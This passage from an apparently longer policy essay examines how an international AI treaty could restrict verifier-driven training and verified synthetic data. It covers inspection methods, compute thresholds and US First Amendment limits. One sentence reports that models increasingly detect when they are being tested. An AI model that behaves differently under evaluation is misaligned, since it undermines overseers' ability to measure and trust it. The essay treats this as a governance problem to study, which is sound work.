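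3. The student goes through RLVR on a further set of tasks with tests.

Suppose the stronger model solves 60% of the 500-problem benchmark. The student solves 45% after the first stage, 55% after the second and 65% after the third.

| Rule | AlphaProof | Code pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on all synthetic data | Covered, if proofs found by search count as synthetic | First two stages covered; the third only if attempts made during training count as data |
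| Ban on verifier-driven training of general-purpose models | Allowed, because it only proves theorems | First stage allowed, the others banned |
| Outcome test | Depends on who counts as the teacher | Clear gain over its earlier self, but too close to call against the stronger model |
| Controls on verifiers and environments | Lean is free, but the 80 million practice statements could be controlled | Tasks and tests controlled, first stage unaffected |
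| Exemptions by domain | Exempt as mathematics | Covered, if code has no exemption |

The outcome test is hard to apply to AlphaProof. If its teacher is the network combined with search, the network alone may never surpass that teacher. By the same comparison, the test would not have covered AlphaGo Zero, even though it could beat every human player. Comparing the final system with the one that began the training would avoid this problem, but the test would then cover every successful training run of any kind.

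AlphaProof also falls outside the ban on verifier-driven training, although it is one of the clearest examples of such training. That may be acceptable, since a theorem prover is not the danger the agreement's drafters have in mind. The method would still be available to anyone who wanted to apply it to a general model, but the ban would cover that use. The limit on computing power would matter much more for AlphaProof than any of the five rules.

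The ban handles the code pipeline better than the other rules do. It stops the two stages that let the student overtake the stronger model but still allows the copying. If the stronger model's owner had filtered the 500,000 solutions before passing them on, the first stage would use verified data too, and the developer might not know this. That would change the result under a rule about data sets, but not under one about training loops.

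None of the five rules handles both cases well. A ban on verifier-driven training above some level of computing power, backed by a comparison with the best approved model, would probably come closest. The ban would restrict the large runs that could produce a frontier gain, and the comparison could reveal a gain that came from somewhere else.

### What inspectors could find out

The draft treaties rely mainly on people to check compliance. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work and live, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The article doesn't mention data. Interviews are a reasonable way to start finding out whether a data set was filtered, because the engineers who built it know. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, which is few enough for regular interviews.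 In their draft, governments could also request inspections of suspected sites. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval, with a maximum of 20 such inspections per country each year.

It is hard to tell from the training data alone whether they were checked. Scher suggests that inspectors use software that recognises AI-written text, which could help to enforce a limit on synthetic data but would not show whether a check had taken place. A correct solution to the problem whose answer is 204 reads the same whether or not the developer discarded 61 other solutions.

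Inspectors who have the answer key and can run the teacher themselves can sometimes tell from a sample of solutions that someone filtered them. Suppose the teacher solves certain problems 5% of the time, and all 20 solutions in a random sample are correct. Without filtering, the chance of this is 0.05^20, or practically zero. If the teacher solves the problems 95% of the time, an unfiltered sample would be entirely correct 36% of the time, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from a perfect sample. The test works best on hard problems, where filtering matters most. It depends on knowing which model wrote the data, and Scher does not propose it.

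Inspectors would also need to know that the data they examine are the data the developer used. Scher cites methods by Choi and colleagues for confirming that a model was trained on a particular data set, but says these methods need more research before anyone can rely on them. With RLVR, there may be no finished data set to examine, because the model writes its attempts during training.

Code review could answer the question more directly. In RLVR, the training code must contain or call whatever assigns the rewards, and in expert iteration some program must select the attempts. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The system would have to be skilled and hard to deceive, and inspectors would need proof that it had examined all the code. Reviewing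 the training code also would not reveal filtering that another organisation did earlier.

Records can fill part of that gap. In the second stage of the code pipeline, the student writes 800,000 programs. If the records show that 320,000 of them entered training, something removed the other 60%. The records alone may not show whether it removed wrong programs or just long ones, but the records and the code together would. Scher suggests that organisations keep auditable records and perhaps a cryptographically signed ledger of their software.

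Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to check whether the records are accurate, an approach that Scher and colleagues include in their draft. Small rounding differences on AI chips have made exact comparisons difficult. A paper that MIRI lists among its June 2026 publications shows that software can predict and reproduce these differences, which would let inspectors check whether a particular model wrote the text that a developer says it wrote.

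Capability tests provide the least information about data. A model's score can rise because of verified data, a stronger teacher, more computing power or a better algorithm. Distillation can raise scores more than RLVR, as it did for DeepSeek, so even a very large gain does not indicate that the student's own training used a verifier. Scher recommends these tests only as a reason to investigate further, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The tests would be more informative at the frontier, because a new model that clearly outperformed every approved model would be unlikely to have gained its abilities by copying one of them.

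If a developer cooperates, inspectors could probably determine from its code and records together whether a verifier shaped the training. That makes compliance with a rule about training loops easier to check than compliance with a rule about data sets. Either rule would be much harder to apply if the developer were hiding the whole project, and the agreement would then depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

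### How much computing the research needs

Distinguishing between the two kinds of data is of limited use if researchers can develop new methods where inspectors cannot see them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models. About half would still have been possible with at most eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, though some of those nine needed many chips at once. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight such chips in the world.

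The study did not cover reinforcement learning or other training after the first stage, where most verified data are used. It notes that later stages usually took less computing than pre-training, so experiments on them may also need less. The published cases fit this. For example, the search-and-training rounds for Reaper-1, the small theorem prover, took 60 days on one older chip. Eight H100s could do the same work in a little over two days if they ran equally close to their maximum speed.

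Scher reports that many ideas that succeed at a small scale fail at a larger one, and that some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. So someone who wanted to use a new filtering method to advance the frontier would eventually need a large training run. Experiments are also using more computing, with the amount rising about 2.5-fold each year in the study of 36 innovations. On that trend, the median experiment that used a significant amount of computing would reach 10^24 operations in 2028.

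A ban could discourage research even if inspectors missed many small violations. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Caputo is more skeptical, arguing that restricting algorithmic breakthroughs would rarely work for long, would invite abuse, and would not be worthwhile outside a few very dangerous areas. He notes that DeepSeek's R1 replicated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within a few months.

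### What automated AI research would change

Interviews and employment records work because few people can advance the frontier. AI systems that could do the research would remove that advantage, since anyone with their weights could run many copies. Most AI research today requires both human experts and computing power, but Scher thinks it would then require only computing power. Barnett concludes that restrictions focused on human researchers would become far less effective.

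Verified data could help AI companies automate their own research. Caputo observes that reasoning models improved most in coding, probably in part because code gives them better feedback on what is correct, and expects companies to use that skill to automate their research. Automation would in turn make verified data easier to produce. AI agents already searched for better training methods in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, and they could also write tests and build training environments.

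Some kinds of monitoring would become easier. Scher notes that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. Developers already scan users' prompts and models' outputs to block prohibited uses, and they could prohibit AI research too. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covers everything would be much harder. The scanning would also have to cover nearly every cluster able to run a capable model, because running one takes few chips.

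Ease of enforcement favours rules about training over rules about research. If an AI system can devise a new filter in an afternoon, a ban on inventing filters will be almost impossible to enforce. A large training run that uses the filter will still need many chips for a long time, at least until algorithms become much more efficient.

### Legal limits in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including much scientific communication. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) examines two proposals, licensing AI models and classifying AI research as secret, and finds that the Constitution significantly constrains both. MIRI, which published the paper, calls it a starting point because the subject is outside MIRI's expertise.

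A ban on publishing research would face the most legal difficulty. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens, is unlawful. The usual test in national security cases comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 and requires direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine that nuclear secrets are classified from the moment someone thinks of them. Scher and colleagues cite this doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research, and acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. Their draft would forbid publishing or teaching prohibited research, which makes it vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

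The law on computer code is less settled. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it allowed the government to consider what the code does. In February 2026 an appeals court ruled on files for making guns with a 3D printer. It held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed, the company that publishes the files, lost because it had not given enough detail about them for the court to decide whether they were expressive. The company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), a request to the Supreme Court, includes the decision.

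In *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), Bloomberg Law interprets the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code, although much will depend on how expressive judges find the code. The law could still change. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, an article on a gun-rights site, that the Supreme Court ordered New Jersey in September to respond to the company's appeal.

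A restriction on verifier-driven training would probably be easier to defend than a restriction on research into it. Under the February ruling, a program that discards wrong solutions inside a company's training system looks mostly functional, while a paper explaining the program to other researchers is much closer to ordinary speech.

Developers might argue that training data are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) contends that the First Amendment protects what AI systems write, mainly because the public has a right to receive information. That argument fits a chatbot's answers better than it fits solutions used only to train another model, although a developer could claim that choosing training data is a form of editing.

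If a court did treat training data as speech, how strictly it reviewed a rule would depend on the rule's wording. Courts are stricter with laws that single out particular subjects than with laws that apply whatever the subject. Exemptions and limits by domain would therefore be harder to defend, since they depend on what the data are about. A rule based on whether a verifier shaped the training does not depend on the subject, though an opponent would surely point out that it burdens text for being correct.

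The government could also argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies a restriction on speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful activities, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. A court might accept a similar argument about the risks of advanced AI, but the government would have less evidence of harm than it had for terrorism or nuclear weapons.

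Requiring permission for each training run would raise a further problem. Where a licence restricts speech, courts generally expect clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Verification by answer key or proof checker would be easy enough to define. But when another model filters the data, the difference between verified data and imitation data is a matter of degree, and a developer might not know which rule applied until an official decided.
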